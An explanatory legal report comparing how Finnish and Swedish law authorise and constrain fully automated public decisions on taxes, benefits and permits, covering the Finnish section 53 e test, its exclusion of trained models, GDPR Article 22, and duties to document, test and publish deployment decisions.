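# Finnish and Swedish law on automated public decisions, and what it offers for the oversight of AI

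## Public decisions by computer in Finland and Sweden

In Finland and Sweden, software can calculate a person's income tax for the year, grant a child benefit or issue a driving licence permit without an official reviewing the decision before it takes legal effect. Finland explicitly allows this under detailed provisions in force since May 2023. Sweden allows it under one clause of its Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how authorities handle cases, in force since July 2018.

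### What an administrative decision is

In an administrative decision, a public authority settles what a particular person or company owes, receives or may do. A tax assessment sets how much someone owes the state. A benefit decision grants, refuses or stops a payment such as student aid. A driving permit allows someone to drive on public roads, which is otherwise prohibited. Each decision takes effect because the authority issued it, whether or not the person agrees.

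That one-sidedness explains the law around such decisions. A customer who dislikes a bank's terms can try another bank, but a taxpayer cannot choose another tax office. The authority therefore needs a basis in law for whatever it demands or refuses. It has to give reasons, because someone who does not know which income figure or condition settled the matter cannot tell whether the decision is correct. The person also needs a way to have mistakes corrected. In Finland, the first step is often a free request for rectification, in which the authority itself reconsiders the decision, followed by an appeal to an administrative court. In Sweden, the general rule is an appeal to an administrative court.

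Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with a human official in mind. Some are unnecessary when software decides, such as the rules on conflicts of interest, because software has no personal ties to applicants. Others are still needed but do not fit automated decisions. Finland's constitution, for example, makes civil servants personally answerable for the lawfulness of what they do, but no civil servant makes the decision in a fully automated case.

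### Three uses of software

An automated decision closes a person's case without a human reviewing and approving it. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, describes the procedure similarly: people define the rules and the process in advance, and nobody separately checks the resulting decision. For driving licence permits, Traficom's online service only grants the permit as the applicant requested it, so the decision carries no instructions for appeal (Traficom, 2024). Conditions for entering and completing the service screen applicants beforehand. Other permits sometimes need a member of staff. A Finn who wants to teach someone to drive privately can get three instruction permits in three years, and more than three only for close relatives such as a child or sibling. Software cannot establish the family tie, so an official must handle applications above the limit (Traficom,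 2025).

Decision support is software that prepares, ranks or drafts while an official makes the final decision. At the Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH), the system can produce a draft, which the officer in charge checks and finalises as a decision. The office does not count this as automated decision-making under the Finnish Administrative Procedure Act. An applicant may get the same letter whether the decision was automated or an officer finalised it from a draft.

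Risk-scoring software picks out people or cases for closer investigation. It often works together with automated decisions, as in Finnish income tax. According to the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle automaattista päätöksentekoa verotus- ja tulliasioissa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), a bill on automated decisions in tax and customs, the Tax Administration first gathers what the taxpayer has declared and what employers, banks and others have reported. Software then applies selection rules to this material, looking for deductions above a set sum, signals from another tax or figures that contradict each other. Being selected does not itself change anyone's tax, but an official examines each selected case and hears the taxpayer before departing substantially from the declared information. In all other cases, the software produces the assessment itself.

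### Written rules and trained models

These uses describe what the software does. Software also differs in how it produces its output, and the basic distinction is between rule-based systems and trained models.

A rule-based system applies conditions that people wrote in advance. The Finnish fee for filing certain tax returns late is a simple example. As the Finnish Government described it in 2022, the fee was three euros for each day of delay, up to 135 euros. After 45 days the taxpayer also owed two per cent of the tax declared late, with that part capped at 15,000 euros. A return filed ten days late thus cost 30 euros, and one filed sixty days late on 10,000 euros of tax cost 335 euros (135 plus 200). An official could calculate the same sum by hand, and anyone who doubts the result can compare the program with the statute condition by condition.

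The Finnish Tax Administration receives thousands of tips about suspected tax evasion every year and uses a trained model to find the low-risk ones that it can close without further action. The model learns from tips that officials have already resolved and predicts what an official would do with a new one. Its formula comes from this data, not from rules written by officials or set out in a statute, and it changes as staff add new cases. The agency says it can trace the model's suggestions if necessary.

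The Finnish Tax Administration uses the word "AI" for both rule-based and statistical systems. It tells taxpayers that AI never decides independently, but its description of the tips mentions decisions made by AI and monitored by staff. These statements are consistent if closing a tip does not count as deciding anyone's taxes. That is a fair reading, but it shows how much can depend on what counts as a decision. The agency also uses large language models, which are trained models that produce text. Employees draft with Microsoft's Copilot and search tax guidance with assistants built with Copilot Studio. The official remains responsible for the answer, and the search assistants have no access to taxpayers' data.

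The Finnish agencies use written rules for automated decisions. Kela, the Social Insurance Institution, which pays most of Finland's basic benefits, rules out machine learning and statistical modelling for these decisions, and Traficom does not use learning AI for them either. Automated decisions can still be refusals. Kela's software can reject a social assistance claim for the charge for a missed health care appointment, because basic social assistance does not cover that expense. Kela's *Kestävyysraportti*, its sustainability report for 2025, sets out a strategy of using AI widely while leaving the final say in significant decisions about customers to a human. A refused claim for last-resort assistance is surely significant to the claimant, so the strategy is hard to reconcile with the practice unless "AI" there excludes software that follows rules written by people. In that case, whether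 Kela requires a human to decide depends on the kind of software and much less on what is at stake.

### How many decisions

The best overall counts come from the Finnish Government's 2022 bill. The Tax Administration made over 16 million decisions a year, nearly three for every resident of the country. In the largest groups of decisions, software handled roughly nine in ten.

| Agency and decision | Decisions a year | Decided wholly by software | Year of source or figure |
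|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish Tax Administration: income tax, individuals | about 5.5 million | about 5 million | 2022 |
| Finnish Tax Administration: income tax, companies and other entities | about 490,000 | about 430,000 | 2022 |
| Finnish Tax Administration: real estate tax | about 2.2 million | over 2 million | 2022 |
| Finnish Tax Administration: withholding rates and advance tax | about 8 million | practically all of the basic calculation | 2021 |
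| Finnish Tax Administration: late-filing fees, self-assessed taxes | about 210,000 | almost all | 2021 |
| Traficom: vehicle tax | about 7.5 million | most | 2022 |

These numbers predate the 2023 statute. The tax figures may well be higher now, because the Finnish Tax Administration expected the new legislation to let it extend automation to car tax, excise duties and some claims for adjustment. The agency estimates that without automation it would need about 2,000 more full-time staff, at a cost of at least 110 million euros a year. Even if that estimate of its own savings is too high, nobody is going to assess five million near-identical returns by hand.

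Kela lists the types of decisions it automates but gives no totals. The 2026 list includes child benefit, the maternity grant, student aid when the student gets what they applied for, and the European Health Insurance Card. It also includes refusing social assistance to people who have not sent in their bank statements, if nothing else in the case requires an official. An older report, AlgorithmWatch's *Finland* (2020), gives some idea of the scale. It describes how a 2018 complaint led an overseer of the authorities to find tens of thousands of automated unemployment benefit decisions at Kela. Recipients had no one to contact for more information.

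Sweden's corresponding agencies, Skatteverket for tax, Försäkringskassan for social insurance and Transportstyrelsen for transport, also decide cases by software, but their volumes can't be inferred from the Finnish counts. *Sweden*, a 2019 survey by Kaun and Velkova, describes the municipality of Trelleborg, which began to automate parts of its social benefit decisions in 2017 and went from eleven caseworkers to three. Kaun and Velkova judged the scheme unlawful under the municipal legislation of that time, so it is better evidence of the appeal of automation than of what Swedish law allowed.

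### The Ombudsman, public access and Article 22

Parliament elects the Parliamentary Ombudsman to investigate whether authorities follow the law. Sweden created the office in 1809, and Finland adopted it in its constitution of 1919. Anyone can complain for free, and the Ombudsman can also open an inquiry without a complaint. The Ombudsman can demand documents and explanations, publish criticism, call for legislation and, in serious cases, prosecute an official, but cannot overturn a tax assessment or award a benefit. Finland's Deputy Ombudsmen decide cases on their own authority, and each country also has a Chancellor of Justice, an overseer appointed by the executive. Legal scholars writing for the Nordic Council of Ministers in 2024 found that the courts were largely absent from the control of digital administration and that the Nordic ombudsmen seemed to be taking the lead.

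Under the principle of public access, documents held by authorities are open to anyone who asks, unless a law makes them secret. The principle dates from the Freedom of the Press Act of 1766, which the Swedish parliament passed when Finland was part of the Swedish realm. It is now in section 12 of Finland's constitution and chapter 2 of Sweden's present Freedom of the Press Act, which is a constitutional law. Magnusson Sjöberg notes in *The Swedish Administrative Procedure Act and Digitalisation* that chapter 2 has specific provisions on material recorded for automatic data processing. For automated decisions, the principle raises the questions of whether program code and decision rules count as documents held by authorities, and which secrecy laws might cover them.

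Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied in both countries since May 2018. Its first paragraph gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing, profiling included, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Tax assessments and benefit refusals plainly do. The second paragraph makes three exceptions:

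- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and also lays down suitable measures to safeguard the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Another paragraph restricts the use of especially sensitive data, such as health information. Authorities that use software to decide taxes and benefits rely mainly on the exception for national law. Traficom names the 2023 provisions as Finland's legal basis under that exception.

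Lawyers have disagreed about whether Article 22(1) of the GDPR is a right that a person must invoke or a ban that applies on its own. Traficom describes it as a right of refusal, while the Finnish Government called it a prohibition in its 2022 bill. The dispute matters little for an authority whose automated decisions are authorised by an adequate statute, because the exception applies on either reading. The word "solely" matters more, because the article does not cover a decision if an official really reviews the draft. The GDPR's scope also matters more because, as Magnusson Sjöberg notes, it concerns only the processing of personal data, which leaves most decisions about companies to national law.

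### From the first registers to the 2023 statute

Public authorities in Finland and Sweden used computer systems to handle cases well before either country legislated specifically for automated decisions. Magnusson Sjöberg dates the first growth of such systems in Sweden to the end of the 1960s, and from the 1970s onwards national registers became the basis for wholly or partly automated decisions. When the Swedish government proposed an earlier Administrative Procedure Act in the mid-1980s, it explained that the Act would also apply to automated processing and that designers of computer routines had to meet its rule-of-law requirements, but the text of the Act did not mention this. In Finland, the tax authorities phased in their present procedure from 2005.

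Sweden's current Administrative Procedure Act took effect on 1 July 2018. Section 28 allows a decision to be made by one official, by several jointly, or by automated means. Finland had no general provision on automated decisions, and its parliament's Constitutional Law Committee objected in 2018 and 2019 to bills that would have regulated automation one agency at a time. In November 2019 a Deputy Ombudsman found the Tax Administration's automated procedure unlawful because there was no proper legislation for it. The Ministry of Justice began drafting a general law in early 2020, the government sent its main bill to parliament in September 2022, and the provisions entered into force on 1 May 2023. Agencies had until 31 October 2024 to bring older systems into line, a deadline Finnish Customs (2024) recorded while adapting its own.

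Finland and Sweden make a good comparison because their administrative systems have much in common. Finland was part of the Swedish realm until 1809 and kept much of its administrative law afterwards, so both countries have an Ombudsman, public access to official documents and a tradition of officials answering personally for their acts. Their legislators made opposite choices on automation, however. Finland's law sets out conditions, checks and duties to inform, while Sweden's permits automated decisions and leaves the rest to general rules. According to Kaun and Velkova, the official commentary on the Swedish clause meets Article 22's call for safeguards by pointing to the protections and right of appeal already in the law.

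Magnusson Sjöberg, who chaired a government inquiry into the law on digital administration, sees merit in each approach. A technology-neutral law goes out of date slowly, but it gives the people who apply it little guidance on foreseeability, equal treatment or transparency. Her example is section 31 of the same Swedish Act, which requires every written decision to have a document showing, among other things, who made it. An automated decision has no such person, and the Act does not explain what to record instead. According to the government's explanatory memorandum, it is enough to record whatever is relevant to the case.

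## Which decisions may be automated

Finland sets the limits through a test in section 53 e of its Administrative Procedure Act. The result depends on the content of the case, whether it concerns a tax, a benefit or a permit. Swedish state authorities have no statutory test and must work out the limits from duties that apply to all their decisions. Swedish municipalities have a list of decisions they may not automate, but neither country lists the decisions that software may make.

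### The Finnish test

Subsection 1 of section 53 e limits the rules to automated decisions, meaning those that no person reviews and approves. In the Finnish Government's *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lagstiftning om automatiserat beslutsfattande*, the 2022 bill behind the general law, reviewing a decision means checking its substance and correctness with the care that the constitution and the Act require of officials. Clicking "approve" does not count as review, so if someone passes a thousand results a day without reading them, those decisions are still automated.

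The rules cover decisions about companies as well as people, but not the day-to-day running of public services. Some acts, such as an entry in a register, can be either a decision or merely the execution of one. In its report on the bill, *Valiokunnan mietintö HaVM 39/2022 vp*, the Finnish Parliament's Administration Committee (Hallintovaliokunta) left authorities to classify such acts under general administrative law.

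Subsection 2 sets the test. An authority may decide a case automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official or another person handling the case has already assessed the parts that do. Either way, the outcome must follow processing rules, which the authority draws up from the applicable law after considering in advance which situations leave room for judgement. Työmarkkinatori's *Instructions and support*, a page by the Finnish employment authorities, correctly presents the official's assessment as an alternative. PRH's English summary joins the two conditions with "and", which, read literally, would mean that an official must assess something in every case.

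The Act does not define case-by-case consideration. *Julkisen hallinnon automaattisen päätöksenteon lainsäädäntö* (Vainio and Helin 2023), a briefing by two ministry officials shortly before the law took effect, gives examples: assessing someone's personal situation, making an overall assessment, judging what is expedient, and weighing the additional information in an application. Because of the last example, somebody may have to read what applicants write if the form has a box for explaining their circumstances.

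In practice, an authority looks for what the Finnish Government called type cases. These are cases that recur with the same essential features and that, in the authority's view, should always be decided the same way under the same rule. They are easiest to identify when the statute is precise, but vague wording does not rule them out. The Government's example was compulsory motor insurance, where the law on damages leaves a great deal to interpretation. An insurer with a settled practice for a certain kind of claim can still write that practice down as a rule. (Private insurers come under the Act when they perform a public task.) The rule can also be a threshold, if income above a certain sum always meets the statutory condition in a given situation.

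The test therefore allows more automation than it first appears to. An authority with decades of practice may automate a much larger share of its cases than one with none, even if the provisions they apply are equally vague. A settled practice can be wrong, and software will then repeat the error in every case. The Government's safeguard was that an authority may automate a type case only if it finds that the rule clearly leads to a lawful result. The rule must also comply with the ban on discrimination and, as Hallintovaliokunta added, with the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child when the case concerns a child.

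Procedural law can also widen the range of decisions that may be automated. Section 26 of the Finnish act on tax assessment procedure lets the tax authority select the cases it examines closely, which limits its duty to investigate the others. With less to investigate, the authority has fewer matters that call for individual judgement. This helps to explain how software can produce the great majority of individual income tax assessments, even though tax law contains many disputed provisions.

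Parliament changed an important phrase in the Government's proposal, which would have allowed automation if the authority had judged in advance that nothing in the case called for case-by-case consideration. The Constitutional Law Committee, which checks bills against the constitution, pointed out that a decision would then be lawful because of the authority's own assessment, whatever discretion the case really involved. The Administration Committee (hallintovaliokunta) reworded the provision so that the case itself must need no such consideration. The authority must still assess this beforehand, but if a court later finds that the law called for individual judgement, the authority cannot defend the decision by showing that it had carefully concluded otherwise.

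The Constitutional Law Committee had already objected that the agency-by-agency bills of 2018 and 2019 did not define precisely enough which decisions authorities could automate. It wanted the law to state the grounds on which they select cases for automation, and it considered automation unsuitable wherever the decision-maker has wide discretion.

### What the test leaves open and what it bars

Section 53 e does not limit automation to particular subjects or to decisions with minor effects. An authority can use it to grant or refuse applications, correct errors in earlier decisions, close lapsed cases and even impose penalties. The draft bill had banned automated decisions on punitive administrative sanctions, but the Finnish Government dropped the ban after consultation because it thought the general test already set the right limit. Software can impose a sanction, such as the daily fee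 for a late tax return, if the law fixes its grounds and amount exactly and the breach is easy to prove. This excludes fines that depend on how blameworthy someone was.

Some cases remain closed to software however mechanical they are:

- Subsection 4 bars automated decisions on requests for rectification and on comparable remedies within the administration.
- Cases that an authority must decide on presentation, a procedure in which one official presents the case and another decides it, need two people who act under official liability.
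- Under section 53 f, the person concerned must be able to demand rectification of the whole decision free of charge, from the authority that made it or from another within the same data controller. This does not apply if the decision grants what the person asked for and affects no other party.

Section 53 f makes automation depend on a right to rectification that another law has to provide. As Hallintovaliokunta stressed, the section does not itself create that right. If the law on a certain permit offers only an appeal to a court, software may grant the permit but not refuse it, even if the refusal depends only on one date in a register. Section 53 f protects only natural persons, so this limit does not apply to a company's application.

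Parliament can make exceptions in special laws, and no authority has to automate anything. An authority that wants to automate decisions must also complete a formal launch procedure, which ends in a published deployment decision.

When officials drafted an earlier version of the test in 2021, even authorities that already automated on a large scale were unsure whether it covered their existing mass decisions. Some bodies that commented on the 2022 draft still could not tell which of their processes they would be able to automate. The final wording is clearer, but it still depends on a distinction that authorities have to draw separately for each statute.

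### Why trained models fall outside

Finland's Information Management Act, the law on how authorities handle data and documents, defines processing rules as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance to steer automatic data processing (section 2, point 16). The amending act, *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023), added this definition, which does not mention artificial intelligence or machine learning.

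The Finnish Government concluded that the provision on automated decisions rules out techniques that work with probabilities instead of rules, including machine learning, because of the form it requires processing rules to take. According to the Government, these rules are an expert's description, in ordinary language and perhaps with a flowchart, of how the conditions in the law become steps in data processing, rather than program code. They state which variables affect the outcome, when a person steps in, and when a case leaves automated processing altogether. Someone at the authority has to approve their lawfulness before launch, so a lawyer must be able to check them.

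A trained model cannot meet these demands, because nobody has written down beforehand how it decides an application, and usually nobody could. The Finnish Parliament's Administration Committee (hallintovaliokunta) likewise found that the requirement in practice excludes AI systems that learn. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, tells its customers that processing "based on learning artificial intelligence applications is not used in making automated decisions".

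Vainio and Helin reached the same result by a different argument, that the ban on automating case-by-case consideration excludes learning AI in practice. This argument is weaker, because somebody could train a model on cases that involve no discretion, such as thousands of correctly calculated housing allowances, and it might predict the amounts very well. The ban would allow such a model, which is excluded only by the requirement that the outcome follow rules written by a person. If Parliament relaxed that requirement, the rest of section 53 e would not exclude trained models.

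An authority that tried to get round the definition with a single rule, such as granting the benefit if the model's score is above 0.7, would almost certainly fail, even though a person would have written the rule in advance. The Government required an acceptable legal basis for every rule by which an authority selects or decides cases, and benefit statutes do not make entitlement depend on a score. The real grounds for the decision would also be inside the model, where the person who approves the rules could not compare them with the statute.

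The Ministry of Justice received 65 responses when it consulted on its first memorandum in 2020. Many supported leaving AI out, at least at first, while some found this too narrow and wanted a technology-neutral law. The 100 responses to the 2022 draft were divided in much the same way. Authorities that mostly calculate lose little by the exclusion. According to Valtiovarainministeriö (2022), the Finnish Ministry of Finance, most Tax Administration decisions follow by calculation or inference from undisputed income data, statutory tax scales and other clear facts. A trained model would only add a chance of error to these calculations. It could offer more in cases with free text, medical certificates or conflicting accounts, but the law often leaves those cases to an official anyway. The definition covers only the decision itself, so trained models may still help a person prepare a case.

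### A worked example

An invented benefit shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a statute grants a monthly payment by this formula, in euros:

monthly amount = 400 − 0.5 × (income − 800), never below zero

| Monthly income | Calculation | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 − 0.5 × (−200) | 500 |
| 1,000 | 400 − 0.5 × 200 | 300 |
| 1,600 | 400 − 0.5 × 800 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 400 − 0.5 × 1,200 = −200 | 0 |

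An applicant with an income of 1,000 euros gets 300 euros. Once the income is known, the decision requires no judgment, and the formula can go into the processing rules almost word for word. The authority may automate this decision. It may also automate the refusal of an applicant who earns 2,000 euros, provided the applicant can demand rectification free of charge.

The first row is less straightforward. Under a literal reading of the formula, someone who earns 600 euros receives 500, and someone who earns nothing receives 800. Perhaps the legislature wanted that, or perhaps it meant 400 to be the full benefit and forgot to say so. The authority has to settle this before it writes the rules, using the statute's other provisions and its preparatory works. This requires legal interpretation but not case-by-case consideration, because the answer will be the same for everyone on a low income.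 An official handling the cases one at a time would face the same question and might not notice it.

Now suppose that the statute also lets the authority disregard income "for special reasons". An applicant with an income of 1,000 euros explains that 200 euros of it go on travel to hospital treatment every month. A person has to judge whether that is a special reason, so a processing rule sends the case to an official. If the official agrees that it is and enters 800 euros as the income that counts, the software calculates 400 − 0.5 × 0 and issues a decision for 400 euros. If the official disagrees, the income stays at 1,000 euros and the software awards 300. In both cases the decision is automated, although a person made the judgement that determined the amount.

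Finnish income tax works the same way. A taxpayer claims a deduction and gives reasons, an official judges whether they meet the statutory conditions, and the software completes the tax assessment from the official's entry and the remaining data.

Section 53 e does not apply if the official draws the whole legal conclusion that this person is to receive 400 euros and the software only prints the letter, because a person has made the decision. With such a simple formula, this differs little from having the software calculate the amount, since whoever settles the income has in effect settled the amount. The difference still matters to the applicant, because only an automated decision must include a notice that software made it.

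Over time, the authority may find that it always accepts documented travel costs for hospital treatment. It can then treat these pleas as a type case and let the software accept them, while all other pleas continue to go to an official. It could not let the software reject every plea that does not mention a hospital, because the words "special reasons" mean that someone must consider circumstances that nobody thought of in advance.

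### Sweden's single clause

Section 28 of the Swedish Administrative Procedure Act lists automated decisions alongside decisions made by one or more officials. It does not exclude any type of decision and has no equivalent of processing rules. Its wording allows a trained model as well as a fixed formula.

The reasons for this brevity are in the preparatory works, the official reports and bills that Swedish lawyers use to interpret statutes. *Automatiserade beslut – färre regler ger tydligare reglering*, a 2014 report by a government committee on digital administration, argued that fewer rules would make regulation clearer. The government's 2017 bill for the new Act treated the clause as a clarification that an authority would not need a provision in a special statute before automating its decisions. The government expected the express mention of automation to help digital administration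 develop, and it left each authority to judge which of its cases were suitable to automate.

Magnusson Sjöberg reads the clause as explicit support for both full and partial automation, but finds that it leaves important questions unanswered, including about AI-based automation. She advises people who apply the Act to read the explanatory memorandum too, because the legislature put much of what concerns digital procedure there. The inquiry that she chaired found in 2018 that both legal obstacles and uncertainty about the law were slowing digitalisation. It based this on 28 meetings with public bodies and companies, held before section 28 took effect, so the finding is not evidence that the clause failed. But it does show that authorities had become more cautious where the law gave no answer, and section 28 settles almost nothing except whether automation is possible at all.

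The limits come from section 23 of the same Act, which obliges an authority to investigate each case as far as its nature requires. If the invented benefit were Swedish, no provision would direct the plea about hospital travel to an official. But software that ignored the plea would leave the case uninvestigated, so if it could not weigh the plea, it would have to pass it to an official. The authority would therefore divide the work between software and officials much as in Finland, but on the basis of a general duty.

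Sweden's constitution also requires authorities to observe equality before the law, objectivity and impartiality. An objective decision considers only what the law makes relevant. Carefully written rules meet this requirement, but a trained model could break it without anyone intending it, for instance by giving weight to a postcode that happened to correlate with refusals in old cases. Magnusson Sjöberg names machine learning as the technique that most challenges foreseeability, equal treatment and transparency. So Swedish law may well forbid many of the uses that the Finnish definition forbids. But a Finnish lawyer can tell that a use is forbidden before launch by reading two provisions, while a Swedish lawyer has to know how the model behaves.

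Laws for specific sectors also limit automation. For example, when a taxpayer disputes an assessment, the Swedish act on tax procedure often requires a specially qualified official who has not decided the question before. Benefit laws contain many phrases like "special reasons", which restrict automation as much in Sweden as in Finland.

A 2020 audit in Sweden gives some evidence of how well general duties work without specific rules. The National Audit Office examined automated decisions at the tax, transport and social insurance agencies, and the title of its report described automation as effective but its control and follow-up as deficient. According to the Finnish Government, which studied the audit while preparing its own bill, the auditors recommended that authorities check whether automated decisions were correct and lawful, document the automation better and clarify who was responsible.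 This criticism concerns how three large agencies worked and does not show whether they automated the wrong decisions. But the agencies had long experience and many lawyers, and the general duties had still not led them to check their results properly.

### Municipalities

Section 28 describes how an authority can make a decision, but the Local Government Act determines who in a Swedish municipality can make it. Municipalities decide on matters such as social assistance and school transport, and the power to do so lies with committees of politicians. A committee could delegate this power to some of its members or to an employee, but the Act did not mention software. A computer that granted social assistance therefore acted without delegated power, even if its results were correct. The national association of municipalities concluded in 2018 that the Act did not allow fully automated decisions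 and that software could only support a human decision-maker. Trelleborg had already introduced automated decisions, and its scheme was open to the same objection.

In 2022, the Swedish Parliament amended the Local Government Act to let a committee delegate a particular case or group of cases to "an automated decision function" from 1 July that year (Svensk författningssamling, *Lag om ändring i kommunallagen (2017:725)*, 2022). The Swedish Government's bill, *Val och beslut i kommuner och regioner* (2022), required that the Administrative Procedure Act apply in full to the handling of the case and that no other legislation prevent the delegation. That autumn, SKR, the same association under its present name, presented the new power to municipalities and regions in its circular *Automatiserat beslutsfattande och ny lag om proportionella val i kommuner och regioner* (2022).

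Some cases a committee may not delegate to anyone, so software cannot decide them either. They include questions about the goals and quality of the municipality's activities, and decisions about individuals that raise matters of principle or are otherwise of major importance. The amended section 38 of chapter 6 then adds four kinds of case that a committee may delegate to a person but not to software:

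- cases in which the decision is subject to legality review, where a court can annul an unlawful decision but not put a better one in its place;
- cases in which the law allows no appeal;
- public procurement;
- systems of choice, in which residents pick among approved providers of a service such as home care.

The Swedish Government's *Automatiserat beslutsfattande och en väl fungerande ordning för val*, a press release on the inquiry behind the reform, gave EU law as the reason for excluding decisions subject to legality review, unappealable decisions and procurement. This fits the safeguards that Article 22 of the GDPR requires, since someone who cannot appeal, or can appeal only on legality, has little protection against a wrong result. The exclusion of legality review also follows from the bill's first condition, because most of the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to those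 municipal cases.

This leaves decisions that people can appeal on the merits, such as social assistance and school transport. Sundsvalls kommun's *Automatiserade beslut för elevresor* (2022) describes how one municipality in northern Sweden prepared for the change. Its lawyers, technical staff and the people who run the services wrote common guidelines, and the municipality intended to automate only cases under clear rules, starting with pupils' travel. Clear rules cover only part of a school transport decision. Under the Education Act, a pupil's right to free transport depends on the length of the route, traffic conditions, disability or some other special circumstance. Software can measure the route, but the other conditions need information that may not be in any register, and judging a "special circumstance" again requires a person. Sundsvall chose to limit automation to cases under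 clear rules, which the Local Government Act does not require.

### Does section 28 satisfy Article 22?

Article 22's exception for national law applies only if that law provides safeguards as well as permission. Section 28 clearly gives permission, but it is disputed whether Swedish law also provides the safeguards.

According to Kaun and Velkova, the Swedish government holds that the general rules suffice. These rules require an authority to investigate, show the person the material in the case before deciding against them, give reasons and correct obvious errors, and they allow an appeal to a court. The wording of the GDPR gives this position some support. Article 22(3) guarantees human intervention only for decisions based on a contract or consent, while for decisions under national law the article refers more loosely to suitable measures. In Finland, Hallintovaliokunta relied on the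 same difference to conclude that Article 22(3) did not apply to the Finnish bill and that lawmakers had more freedom to choose the safeguards.

Critics point to recital 71 of the GDPR, which says that safeguards should in any case include specific information, human intervention, a chance to state one's view, an explanation and a way to challenge the decision. Recitals are not binding in the way articles are, but the Finnish Government noted that the EU's Court of Justice gives them considerable weight. To be safe, it wrote a human review into its law. It also argued that an appeal to an administrative court cannot replace human intervention, because the person must be able to turn to the body that controls the data and made the decision. If that is right, Sweden's main safeguard, the right to appeal to a court, does not count as human intervention.

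The Court of Justice strengthened this criticism in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It treated Article 22(1) as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, which settled the disagreement over whether the article creates a right or a ban. It also read recital 71 into the exception for national law, so that suitable measures include at least the right to human intervention by the controller, to express one's view and to challenge the decision. It is now difficult to argue that national lawmakers can leave out human intervention.

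Sweden's defence now depends on whether its law provides such a right, which varies by sector. Someone who disagrees with the tax or social insurance agency can demand that the agency reconsider, and in tax a qualified official often has to do so. These procedures come close to the Finnish request for rectification, and they cover a large part of Sweden's automated decisions. The defence is weakest in other sectors, where people may have only the Administrative Procedure Act. Under that Act, an appeal goes first to the authority that made the decision, which must change it if it is obviously wrong in an important respect and the change is quick and simple. The Act does not guarantee that a person will look at the appeal at that stage.

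The municipal reform makes the government's position harder to defend. In 2022 Parliament barred municipalities from automating decisions that cannot be appealed, a restriction the inquiry had justified by EU law. Section 28 has no such exception for state authorities, although special laws rule out appeals against some of their decisions too. If EU law requires the exception for municipalities, it is difficult to see why it would not require it for state authorities. They can avoid the problem by not automating those decisions, but the Act does not oblige them to.

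### Norway and Denmark

Norway's parliament passed a new Administration Act in 2025, which developed from a 2019 committee draft. The draft let the government allow fully automated decisions in particular fields by regulation, and it let authorities automate without a regulation if the decision intruded little on the individual. The Norwegian committee's test therefore took into account how much a decision matters to the person, whereas the Finnish test depends only on whether the case leaves something to judge. According to the Finnish Government, the draft also required authorities to publish the legal content of their systems, subject to secrecy rules. Denmark has no general clause on automated decisions in its Public Administration Act. Instead, its ministries have checked since 2018 whether new bills are "digital-ready", which means among other things that they should use objective criteria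 where possible. For the invented benefit, a Danish ministry would have had to consider whether the statute should include the words "special reasons" at all.

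## Checks before and after a system goes live

An automated decision can be wrong even when the case is suitable for automation. The authority may have misread the statute when it wrote the rules, the program may not follow the rules, or it may follow them but use outdated information. To deal with these errors, chapter 6 a of Finland's Information Management Act requires authorities to document, test and monitor their automated procedures. According to the bill that went to the Eduskunta, Finland's parliament, in 2022, the purpose was to help determine which officials are liable and to promote good administration. Sweden has no general chapter of this kind.

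A small system at PRH, the patent and registration office, shows how the chapter works. PRH can charge a company a fee if its address is missing from the trade register and it does not supply one when asked. Software has imposed this fee since 27 January 2025, according to PRH's deployment decision, *Päätös automaattisen ratkaisumenettelyn käyttöönotosta* (2025). Most cases require little judgement because the register shows whether there is an address.

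### Writing down the rules

Under section 28 a, PRH must document its processing rules clearly and fully enough to demonstrate that they are lawful. The documentation must show in particular:

- how the authority ensures that the procedure does not discriminate;
- how it investigates the case sufficiently, including how it hears the person or company concerned;
- how it gives reasons for the decision, or why it may leave them out.

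For this fee, the hearing is the difficult part. PRH's request gives the company a chance to respond, but a letter may well fail to reach a company that has no registered address. The rules have to specify where the request goes and how long the software waits for a reply. They also have to cover a company that replies with an explanation but no address, which probably means sending the reply to an official. Describing the hearing in writing should reveal any gaps in these rules.

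Each document must show when it was approved and by whom. The approver's task is to check that the content is lawful. The authority must also record who is responsible for each duty in the chapter, because these people may have to answer for errors personally. It must keep the approved documents for at least five years, counted from the start of the year after it stops using the procedure. If PRH retired the fee system in June 2030, it would have to keep its documents until the end of 2035.

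A draft of the law, in the City of Helsinki's copy of *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen*, listed nine items to document, including every step of the process, the sources of the data and the information security measures. The Act's shorter list saves work for an authority with simple rules, but an authority with complicated rules has to decide for itself how much detail is enough.

### Testing the software and the data

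Under section 28 b, the authority must make sure that the procedure matches the documentation before launch and whenever it changes the procedure. It must also document its main quality measures, name someone responsible for them, and make sure that automatically produced letters use good language.

Approval and testing catch different errors. If the law gave companies 30 days to respond and a programmer counted from the wrong date, testing against the documentation should find the mistake. But if the documentation itself allowed only 14 days, the software would pass every test and still charge companies too early. Only the person who compares the rules with the statute during approval could prevent that.

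The Act does not specify how to test. The draft would have required authorities to test according to a plan, with suitable methods and test material, and to document the results. The final wording lets an authority decide how many test cases to run, as long as it can defend its choice.

Correct software also needs correct data. Section 28 f requires the authority to use appropriate technical measures, based on a risk assessment, to ensure that the data is up to date and free of errors. For example, if a company filed its address yesterday but the register does not yet show it, the software would follow its rules and wrongly charge the fee.

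### The deployment decision

When this work is complete, the authority responsible for the procedure must make a deployment decision before it starts using the software. Section 28 d sets out the minimum contents:

1. the reasons, including the conditions for using the procedure and the provisions applied;
2. a list of the documents on which the decision rests;
3. the planned starting date and the date of the decision;
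4. who made the decision;
5. contact details for further information.

The authority must make a new decision if a change requires it to reassess the conditions for automation. Rewording the fee letter would not normally require one, but letting software deal with replies that officials used to read almost certainly would. The authority must publish the current decision on its website.

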